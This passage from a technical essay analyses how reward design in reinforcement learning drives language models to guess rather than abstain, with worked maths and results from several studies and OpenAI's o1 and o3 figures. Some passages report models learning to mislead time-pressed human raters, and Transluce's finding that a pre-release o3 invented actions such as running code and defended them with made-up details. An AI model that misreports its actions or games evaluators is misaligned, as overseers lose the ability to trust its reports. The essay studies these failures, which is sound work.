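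So far the number of false answers has not gone up, but it can when a model is able to abstain and the reward favours confident replies over "I don't know". The size of the increase can be calculated from the PPO objective given earlier, which is expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model.

Take two possible replies to the same prompt, a confident one (a) and an abstention (b). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one to the other can't improve the objective. The reward minus β log(π_new/π_start) must therefore be the same for both replies. Rearranging gives

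$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, training multiplies the old odds of a confident reply by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β.

Consider a group of questions that the model cannot answer reliably. It starts by replying confidently 40% of the time and abstaining otherwise, so the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose confident replies earn 1 more than abstentions, whether right or wrong, and β is 0.5. The odds are multiplied by e², about 7.4, and become 4.9. Confident replies now make up about 83% of the total. If one confident reply in five is right, the outcomes per 100 questions are:

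| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong | 32 | 66 |
| Abstained | 60 | 17 |

The model has lost no knowledge, and its accuracy has doubled. Its wrong-answer rate has also doubled, from 32% to about 66%, and this increase is four times the gain in right answers, measured in percentage points. The penalised score therefore falls whenever λ is above 0.25.

The gap of 1 and the β of 0.5 are illustrative. In practice β is often much smaller, so a much smaller bias can have the same effect. Leng and colleagues started with a β of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for Llama3-8B. At 0.01, a reward gap of 0.02 would produce the same factor of 7.4. But PPO normally stops well short of the optimum. They trained for a single pass over 20,480 prompts, and the estimated confidence under ordinary PPO rose by only a point or two. The formula gives the direction of the pressure and its eventual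 result, but it is a poor forecast of any particular run.

An inexpensive check before training is to collect questions that the model gets wrong, write an abstention for each, and have the reward model score both the false answer and the abstention. If the false answers score higher on average, PPO will push the model towards guessing. If abstentions scored 1 higher instead, by the same calculation confident replies would fall from 40% to about 8% and the wrong-answer rate from 32% to about 7%. Such a reward could also make the model abstain on questions it can answer correctly, so the check should include some of those too.

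### When the raters miss the error

The calculation assumed that confident replies earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong. The bias towards confidence would matter less if reward models could reliably detect false answers, but they are trained on human judgements, and people miss errors too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators only a few minutes to judge each item, either an answer to a question about a long passage or a computer program. After training on human preferences, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. A developer who used human approval as the regression test would have reported an improvement. Evaluators with more time would presumably have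 caught more of the errors, but the contractors who rank responses for a reward model also work under time pressure.

PPO-M also has this problem. It doesn't need reference answers, because it uses people's choices as a stand-in for quality. If people chose a persuasive but false response, it trains the reward model to favour high confidence in that response.

Preference data may also help explain why TruthfulQA scores rose for GPT-4 but fell in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues trained four models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, which did not target truthfulness. The reward model used for PPO agreed with people's rankings on only 69% of held-out pairs. The average fall of 25% in TruthfulQA scores is probably relative rather than in percentage points, because guessing among four or five options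 would score 20–25% and models this small have little room to fall 25 points.

Most of that fall came at the supervised step, so a biased reward can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues also found that the share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly at the supervised step. They suggest that the models learned from the data to go along with whatever a user claims. Such a model might also accept the misconceptions behind many TruthfulQA questions, but they did not test this.

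Replacing human raters with a program that checks answers removes the problem of persuasive errors, but it doesn't make a model well calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports overconfidence after training on checked answers too. It attributes this to the model's reasoning, which has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability of the answer's words doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. Adjusting those probabilities during training cut ECE by up to 9 points and kept accuracy about the same. For a model that reasons before it answers, a before-and-after comparison based on the probability of the final letter, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-4, could therefore be misleading. Asking each question many times, as Wei and colleagues did with SimpleQA, avoids this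 problem but requires many more runs.

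## PPO on maths problems: models stop saying "I don't know"

When a program checks the answers, a persuasive error gets no reward, but "I don't know" usually gets none either. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this affects abstention by training four open models with PPO on competition maths problems and then asking them questions that have no answer. After training, the models hardly ever abstained.

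Two of the models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) already had instruction tuning, and two (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) did not. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 maths contest problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

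Under this reward the answering threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more reward on average than abstaining. The reward doesn't favour guessing on questions with no answer, because no guess can be right. But the training problems all had answers, and a model that stops abstaining on those can easily start guessing on unanswerable questions too.

### Making a problem unanswerable

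Shi and colleagues needed unanswerable problems that look solvable, so they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems by deleting a key condition, making one vague, making one impossible, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question. The model could also decline to rewrite a problem. They call the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

In one example, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, so the only answer is 7. Without that condition, the integers could run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52 with 21 erased. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

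Crowd workers could not reliably judge problems at this level, so two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples themselves. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites to be correct, meaning properly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both raters accept 87% of the items, they agree on 77% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.519 then corresponds to agreement on about 89%. So they would have disagreed on roughly one problem in nine. The paper says that they settled disagreements by discussion, so the figure presumably describes their ratings before that.

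One of the paper's examples shows why they might disagree. In it, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the solver has to find "the previous angle". A reader who takes this to mean the angle just mentioned can answer 22.5 degrees. Errors like this matter mainly when SUM problems are used for training, because a model that solves a supposedly unanswerable problem gets a reward of 0. The SUM test set is safer, since people verified all 246 of its problems.

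### Refusal before and after training

Besides the SUM test set, Shi and colleagues used 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, an existing human-written set, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. They measured the refusal rate, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on UMWP fell from 0.30 to 0.08. With 600 questions, that drop is about ten standard errors even treating the two runs as independent, so chance can't explain it. Refusal rates also fell for the other models, by more than 80% in some cases, but they were already low. Averaged over the three tests, every model started between 0 and 0.2.

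The grader counted a reply as a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the box for its final answer. A reply that explained what was missing counted as a hallucination if those words weren't in the box. PPO on maths problems trains a model to put a number in the box, so some of the drop in refusals could be a change of format. Reading a sample of the replies would show how much.

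The experiment also can't show whether the models forgot any facts, because none of its factual questions has an answer.

### Mixing in unanswerable problems

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, on which only "I don't know" earned 1. These are the refusal rates after standard PPO and after PPO with the mix:

| | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test set |
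|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The remedy worked on the three larger models but mostly failed on the smallest, which needed a 30% mix. The rise on SelfAware is striking because the training contained only maths. Shi and colleagues think the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, but a model that refused every factual question would also score 1.00 on this test. Ruling that out would require asking the same models factual questions they could answer before the training.

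The mix changes the answering threshold. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, and a share u of the training problems are not. If it would solve an answerable version with probability p, an answer earns (1 − u)p on average and an abstention earns u. Answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{u}{1-u}$$

With u = 0.1 the threshold is 0.11, so by abstaining the model gives up only a few problems it was unlikely to solve. The threshold rises to 0.43 at u = 0.3 and to 1 at u = 0.5, where answering is never the better choice unless the model sees some sign that the problem is solvable. In practice models do see such signs, but they still lost more correct answers as u rose, as expected. With a 50% mix, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45, and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25.

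At 10% the accuracy losses were smaller. Across four models and five sets of answerable maths problems, accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in five and rose in one. The largest losses, of up to 10 points, were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the variation in a model's answers but not the variation due to the choice of problems. All four models did worse on AMC23, but they were tested on the same problems, so the four drops aren't independent evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fall from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of 1,320 school problems, is better evidence of a real drop.

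Under this remedy, abstaining on an answerable problem still earns 0, however unlikely the model is to solve it. The mix therefore trains a model to abstain when nobody could answer, but gives it little reason to abstain on a factual question whose answer exists but which it doesn't know, such as an obscure person's birthday.

### The three causes in the FSPO paper

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, look for the cause in the way reinforcement learning proceeds. They argue that a reward of 1 or 0 leads to hallucinations in three ways:

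- **Noisy updates.** When right answers are rare, most samples produce no update and a few produce a large one. If the chance of a right answer is p, the standard deviation of the update relative to its mean is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.
- **Randomness.** The model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, and varied answers include more false ones.
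- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so nothing pushes it to change.

The mathematical argument is weaker than it looks. In Li and Ng's theorem, the variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). They describe this variance as extremely high for small p, but it shrinks as p approaches 0, and only the noise relative to the mean grows. The dead end explains why an existing error survives training, but not why a new one appears. The argument for randomness assumes that training will preserve enough variety for the model to keep exploring, which the reward alone doesn't guarantee.

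The experiments test these causes only indirectly. Li and Ng compared six pairs of released models, each with one ordinary model and one built for long reasoning, and found more hallucinations in the reasoning models. But in four of the pairs, the reasoning model was distilled, meaning it learned by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These pairs showed the steepest drops in score. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7% and its distilled counterpart 6.9%. OpenAI's o1, which did go through reinforcement learning, scored higher than GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's factual tests.

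One of those tests, from the HaluEval benchmark, asks a model which of two answers is correct, so guessing should score 50%. The distilled 7B model scored 11.6%, which is too far below chance for ignorance to explain. The model more likely gave unusable replies or systematically preferred the wrong option, and Li and Ng's comparison doesn't separate these problems from hallucination.

The proposed remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. It rewards sentences that the passages support and penalises those they contradict, whether or not the final answer is correct. After FSPO training on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval. FSPO also beat ordinary training on the same data, which is good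 evidence that checking the steps helps. But direct feedback on false sentences would probably help whatever their cause, so its success is only weak evidence for the three causes.

### Evidence that knowledge survives

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning leaves stored facts largely intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or using software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, under dozens of settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to a question and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. They then tested older abilities on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older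 abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them much more.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far the fine-tuned model diverges from the starting model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. In their language-model experiments, a curve based on divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

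But a model can diverge little from its starting point and still lose most of its tendency to say "I don't know". Cutting its refusal rate from 30% to 8%, and changing nothing else, produces a divergence of only 0.15. By comparison, making it always give an answer that it used to give 1% of the time produces a divergence of 4.6. The benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used would mostly miss this loss, because they score right answers and don't count abstentions.

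Supervised fine-tuning on new facts can make a model lose knowledge it already had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model thousands of new facts this way, and its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. Training only on familiar facts caused no such fall. PPO on maths problems supplies no new facts, so there is less reason to expect this kind of loss.

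Reinforcement learning can improve recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward and had them answer without reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 21.4% to 34.1% with GRPO and to 32.5% with PPO. On SimpleQA, the models started at around 4–5% and did not improve.

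The gain seems to come from facts that the models already stored but rarely produced. After training, one or two attempts at a question succeeded as often as 16 or 32 had before, and with 256 attempts the original models nearly matched the trained ones. Training had turned correct answers from unlikely outputs into the most likely ones, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Ng's idea that training keeps a model's output random.

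Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts and tested it on unrelated, well-documented ones that it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these from 0 to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 0.96%. Because the test included only facts that the model had failed to recall, the score could only go up, and the test can't detect facts that the model lost. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is still informative, because this limitation applied equally to both methods.

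### More right answers and more wrong ones

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as did Li and Ng, and the two papers came to opposite conclusions. R1 scored 24 points higher at recalling what medical codes stand for and 8 points higher on questions about little-known entities, but 8 points lower on TruthfulQA and 19 points lower on HaluEval. Both results can hold, because a model can recall more facts and also make more false claims. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, since released models differ in more than one stage of training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

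The clearest demonstration comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, who counted right and wrong answers separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO under two rewards. The binary reward treats abstentions like wrong answers. The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, without access to documents (the abstentions are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from 100%):

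| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the binary reward, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and the wrong-answer rate by 10.2 points. A researcher would conclude from the first figure alone that training had improved recall, and from the second alone that it had caused hallucinations. Accuracy on attempted questions hardly moved, from 38% to 37%, which is roughly what one would expect if the model kept its knowledge and began to answer questions on which it used to abstain. The update raises the penalised score only when λ is below 0.45.

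Forgetting can still go unnoticed in totals like these if the model lost some facts and recovered others. A developer can check by looking up the old version's response to each question the new version gets wrong. If the old version was right, the model may have lost the fact, which calls for a closer look at what the update trained on. If the old version abstained, the model has become more willing to guess, which calls for a change in the reward.

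### Paying for abstention or honest confidence

The three-way reward is the penalised score with λ = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. GRPO applies this rule without estimating that chance, because an abstention scores above the average of its group of sampled answers exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In that case, training makes abstention more likely.

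The three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy by only about one point. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, but also cut its wrong-answer rate from 61.4% to 12.9%. Wei, Yang and colleagues lead with a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, which comes from a test in which Llama could use retrieved documents and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

A reward can also pay for stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

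$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, and it is a proper loss, unlike the PPO-C rule of Leng and colleagues. If the chance of being right is p, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. With a 20% chance, honesty earns 0.04, while claiming 90% confidence earns −0.45.

The limit on the size of the penalty matters too. A logarithmic penalty is also proper but has no limit. Under it, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would get an average reward of −0.19. It could get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With the Brier score, this would never raise the average reward, because a model that accurately reports its chance p of being right gets p² on average, which is never negative.

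According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it substantially and kept accuracy about as high, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. RLCR doesn't directly reward abstention, since even an answer that is unlikely to be right earns a small reward on average. But if the stated confidence is reliable, a developer can withhold answers below any threshold and change λ later without retraining the model.

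## From o1 to o3: more correct answers and more false ones

In the TruthRL experiment, a small open model gave more right answers and more wrong ones after training with a right-or-wrong reward. In April 2025, OpenAI reported the same combination in o3, a flagship model it released alongside the smaller o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trained them, like their predecessor o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning.

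In the system card for the two models, OpenAI compares them with o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The table adds a remainder, which is the abstention rate if both of the card's rates are shares of all questions:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |
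| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than the other two, because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. Size can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had earlier reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of only 14.8% for o3-mini, another small model. The difference between o1 and o3 was less expected. OpenAI observes that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones, but says more research is needed to find the cause. OpenAI first published the card with only the PersonQA figures and later added SimpleQA, where it calls the effect minor.

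### What the extra answers were worth

The card doesn't give a denominator for the hallucination rate. Accuracy and hallucination rate can't both be shares of attempted answers, because o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63% rather than 100%. If both are shares of all questions, abstentions on PersonQA fell 29 points, from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3, while correct answers rose 12 points and wrong answers rose 17.

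The SimpleQA figures support this reading. Under it, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, the same rate OpenAI published for it five months later. That rate would be about 5% if the hallucination rate were the wrong share of attempted answers, and about 17% if it were the wrong share of non-correct replies. The later figures come from a different run, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive. Using attempted answers as the denominator would change little anyway. On PersonQA, abstentions would fall from 44% for o1 to 12% for o3, right answers would still rise by 12 points, and wrong answers would rise by 20.

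On the first reading, o1's penalised score on PersonQA is 47 − 16λ and o3's is 59 − 33λ. o3 is better only if λ is below 12/17, or about 0.71. At λ = 1, o1 leads by 31 points to 26. On SimpleQA, o3's extra answers added 2 points of right answers and 7 of wrong ones, so o3 is better only if λ is below about 0.29. By this measure the effect on SimpleQA isn't minor, because although o3 gave fewer extra answers there than on PersonQA, a larger share of them were wrong.

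Of the extra answers that o3 gave on PersonQA, 41% (12 in 29) were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. This is roughly what we would expect if o3 had the same knowledge as o1 but also answered questions on which o1's confidence was low. As with TruthRL, the totals can't rule out that o3 gained some facts and lost others, and OpenAI has not published the individual replies.

### How SimpleQA was built

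Wei and colleagues had people hired to write and check data, called trainers, write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. A question about a TV character's partner, for example, had to name the season. The trainer supplied a link supporting the answer and then checked four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the trainer had to write a different question. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

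As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases, and the trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions, such as reputable sources that disagreed about a date. Wei and colleagues therefore put the set's error rate at around 3%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected faulty answers to make *SimpleQA Verified*.

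The grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with the grader on only two. They did not evaluate the grader more formally.

For a single overall score they use the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. With c right answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

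$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

Answering one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, c/(N + A). At an F-score of 49%, guessing therefore helps whenever that chance is above about one in four. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards some guessing and suggest the penalised score as an alternative. The F-scores of o1 and o3 are 49.2% and 49.0%, so a developer who tracked only this number would have seen almost no change, although the wrong-answer rate rose by 7 points.

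### More than chance

OpenAI hasn't published the number of questions in PersonQA, but one can work out how many it would take to rule out chance. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates a₁ and a₂ is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}$$

For hallucination rates of 16% and 33%, the standard error of the difference is 0.60/√n, where n is the number of questions. The 17-point rise exceeds 1.96 standard errors with about 50 questions, and the 12-point gain in accuracy does so with about 130. If PersonQA asks several questions about each person, the results for those questions will tend to be correlated, and the test would need more questions.

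SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.07 points. The 7-point rise in wrong answers is 6.5 standard errors, while the 2-point gain in accuracy is only 1.9. On these totals, the evidence for an increase in false answers is much stronger than the evidence for an increase in right ones.

These calculations account only for the choice of questions, but scores can also vary for other reasons. OpenAI's April card reports that o4-mini got 20% of SimpleQA questions right and 79% wrong. In September, OpenAI published figures of 24% and 75%, taken from the GPT-5 system card. A 4-point shift on the same 4,326 questions is too large for ordinary variation between runs, so the prompt, settings, grader or model had probably changed. The shift is also twice o3's accuracy gain over o1. Comparing models within one card avoids some of this problem, but OpenAI notes that its o1 figures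 come from the latest live version, not the one it launched.

### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

A difference beyond chance shows that o3 behaves differently from o1, but not which part of the training was responsible. Both models went through reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding it. They may also differ in pretraining, in the data for later stages and in how long each stage lasted. OpenAI trained o3 to search the web and run programs while it reasons. A model that learned with a search engine may have had less practice at saying "I don't know" when it can't search. This is a guess, but OpenAI's figures don't rule it out.

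Older results count against the simplest version of the story, in which reinforcement learning for reasoning always makes models guess. In the 2024 SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's first reasoning models abstained more often than its ordinary models of the time:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
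| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% |

These pairs aren't controlled comparisons either. But if reasoning models abstained more than their ordinary counterparts in 2024 and hardly at all in April 2025, the details of the training must matter more than the use of reinforcement learning. The reward is the most obvious possible explanation. A right-or-wrong reward removed nearly all refusals from the small models that Shi and colleagues trained on maths problems, while a reward that separated abstentions from errors had the opposite effect in TruthRL. OpenAI has not said how it rewarded abstentions in o1 or o3.

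*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a different kind of false claim. The model often made up actions it had supposedly taken to reach an answer. For instance, it claimed to have run a program when it could not run one, and when the user questioned this, it made up more details to defend the claim. Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its ordinary GPT models.

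Transluce's researchers suggested several possible causes connected with training. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't encourage a model to report that it can't solve a problem. Training with a code tool might also teach a model to imitate the tool when it is absent, if the imitation sometimes leads to the right answer. And the model has no access to its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asks how it got an answer, it can only make up an explanation or reply that it doesn't know. Transluce could not inspect the training, so these are hypotheses. If the last one is right, a model could give false explanations even if its knowledge and willingness to abstain had not changed. PersonQA and SimpleQA wouldn't detect these, since they grade only the answer to a factual question.

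To test whether reinforcement learning caused the change in o3, OpenAI would have to run PersonQA on checkpoints from before and after that training stage, with everything else fixed. Varying only the reward, as in TruthRL, would also test the mechanism.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a general explanation for why models guess. It has two parts, and the first concerns pretraining. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors, and a classifier has to tell them apart. A language model can serve as the classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

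$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_class is the share of statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers but only two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. If both terms are negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of the statements produces false ones at least 20% of the time.

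Facts without a pattern are the hardest to classify. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the birthday can only guess. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

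The bound applies to models that stay calibrated in this sense. Later training can escape it by replacing doubtful answers with "I don't know", which makes δ large. The second part of the explanation, about scoring, covers why false answers survive anyway. Plain accuracy gives abstentions no credit, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still place an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

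In the accompanying web article, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose training methods and model versions that score well on them, even though the benchmarks aren't training rewards. This is plausible, but it can't by itself explain the change from o1 to o3, because accuracy was the main benchmark measure for both. Something else must have differed, such as how strongly training rewarded correct answers or how it scored abstentions.

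### Replies to the argument

The main dispute is over whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument of Kalai and colleagues alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Both sides can be right because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer, which would include an abstention, while Kalai and colleagues count only false answers. The second definition is more useful for someone who has to choose between a wrong answer and "I don't know".

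*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that benchmarks reward guessing, but argues that this amplifies a baseline of unavoidable errors. It also gives more weight to the bias of reward models towards confident, fluent answers. That emphasis is useful when looking for the cause of a regression, because a change in the reward could explain why the wrong-answer rate doubled between two models, while an unavoidable baseline can't. A developer who fixed the benchmarks but kept a reward model that scores confident answers higher would still be training the model to guess.

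Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule, in the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy for hallucination, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

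Without a stated rule, the remedy reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the rule added to each question, using penalties equivalent to λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9. This time, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at λ = 3 and 9, so they answered too often even when given the rule.

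The result at λ = 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because Kalai and colleagues used a different remedy there. With no penalty the model has no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. More importantly, the experiment involved no training. It shows that open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt such a remedy, but not that they would adopt it or that models trained under these rules would hallucinate less. The proposal is still useful for regression testing. Running the same questions at several stated penalties, rather than with a single prompt, shows whether an update has made the model worse at adjusting its abstentions to the penalty.

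### A fall in accuracy that was an improvement

Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 24% with o4-mini to 22% with the later gpt-5-thinking-mini, while the wrong-answer rate fell from 75% to 26%. With 4,326 questions, the fall in accuracy is about 2.2 standard errors, so a developer who tested only accuracy at the usual 95% level would report a significant regression.

o4-mini attempts 51 more questions in every 100 than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and gets 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Its extra answers are right only 4% of the time, compared with 41% for o3's extra answers on PersonQA. When an update raises both counts, the break-even λ is the gain in right answers divided by the gain in wrong ones, so it is 0.04 here and 0.71 for the change from o1 to o3. Reporting this ratio next to the three counts lets readers choose their own penalty for a false answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini also has the higher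 F-score, 30% to 24%, though the F-score did not reveal the change from o1 to o3.

The two models are separate releases, so comparing them can't show for certain what any one stage of training did. But gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, and it abstains on 52% of the questions. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't necessarily make it answer nearly everything, as o4-mini does.

### Scores since then

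Later models answer more questions correctly, but published scores don't show a steady decline in guessing. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 39% each. The hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. These rates are shares of the 61% of replies that were not fully correct, so about 39% of all Grok 4's replies and 49% of GPT-5's were wrong.

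Some figures for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, come from the website Live in the Future, a weaker source. The last two columns are calculated from the others:

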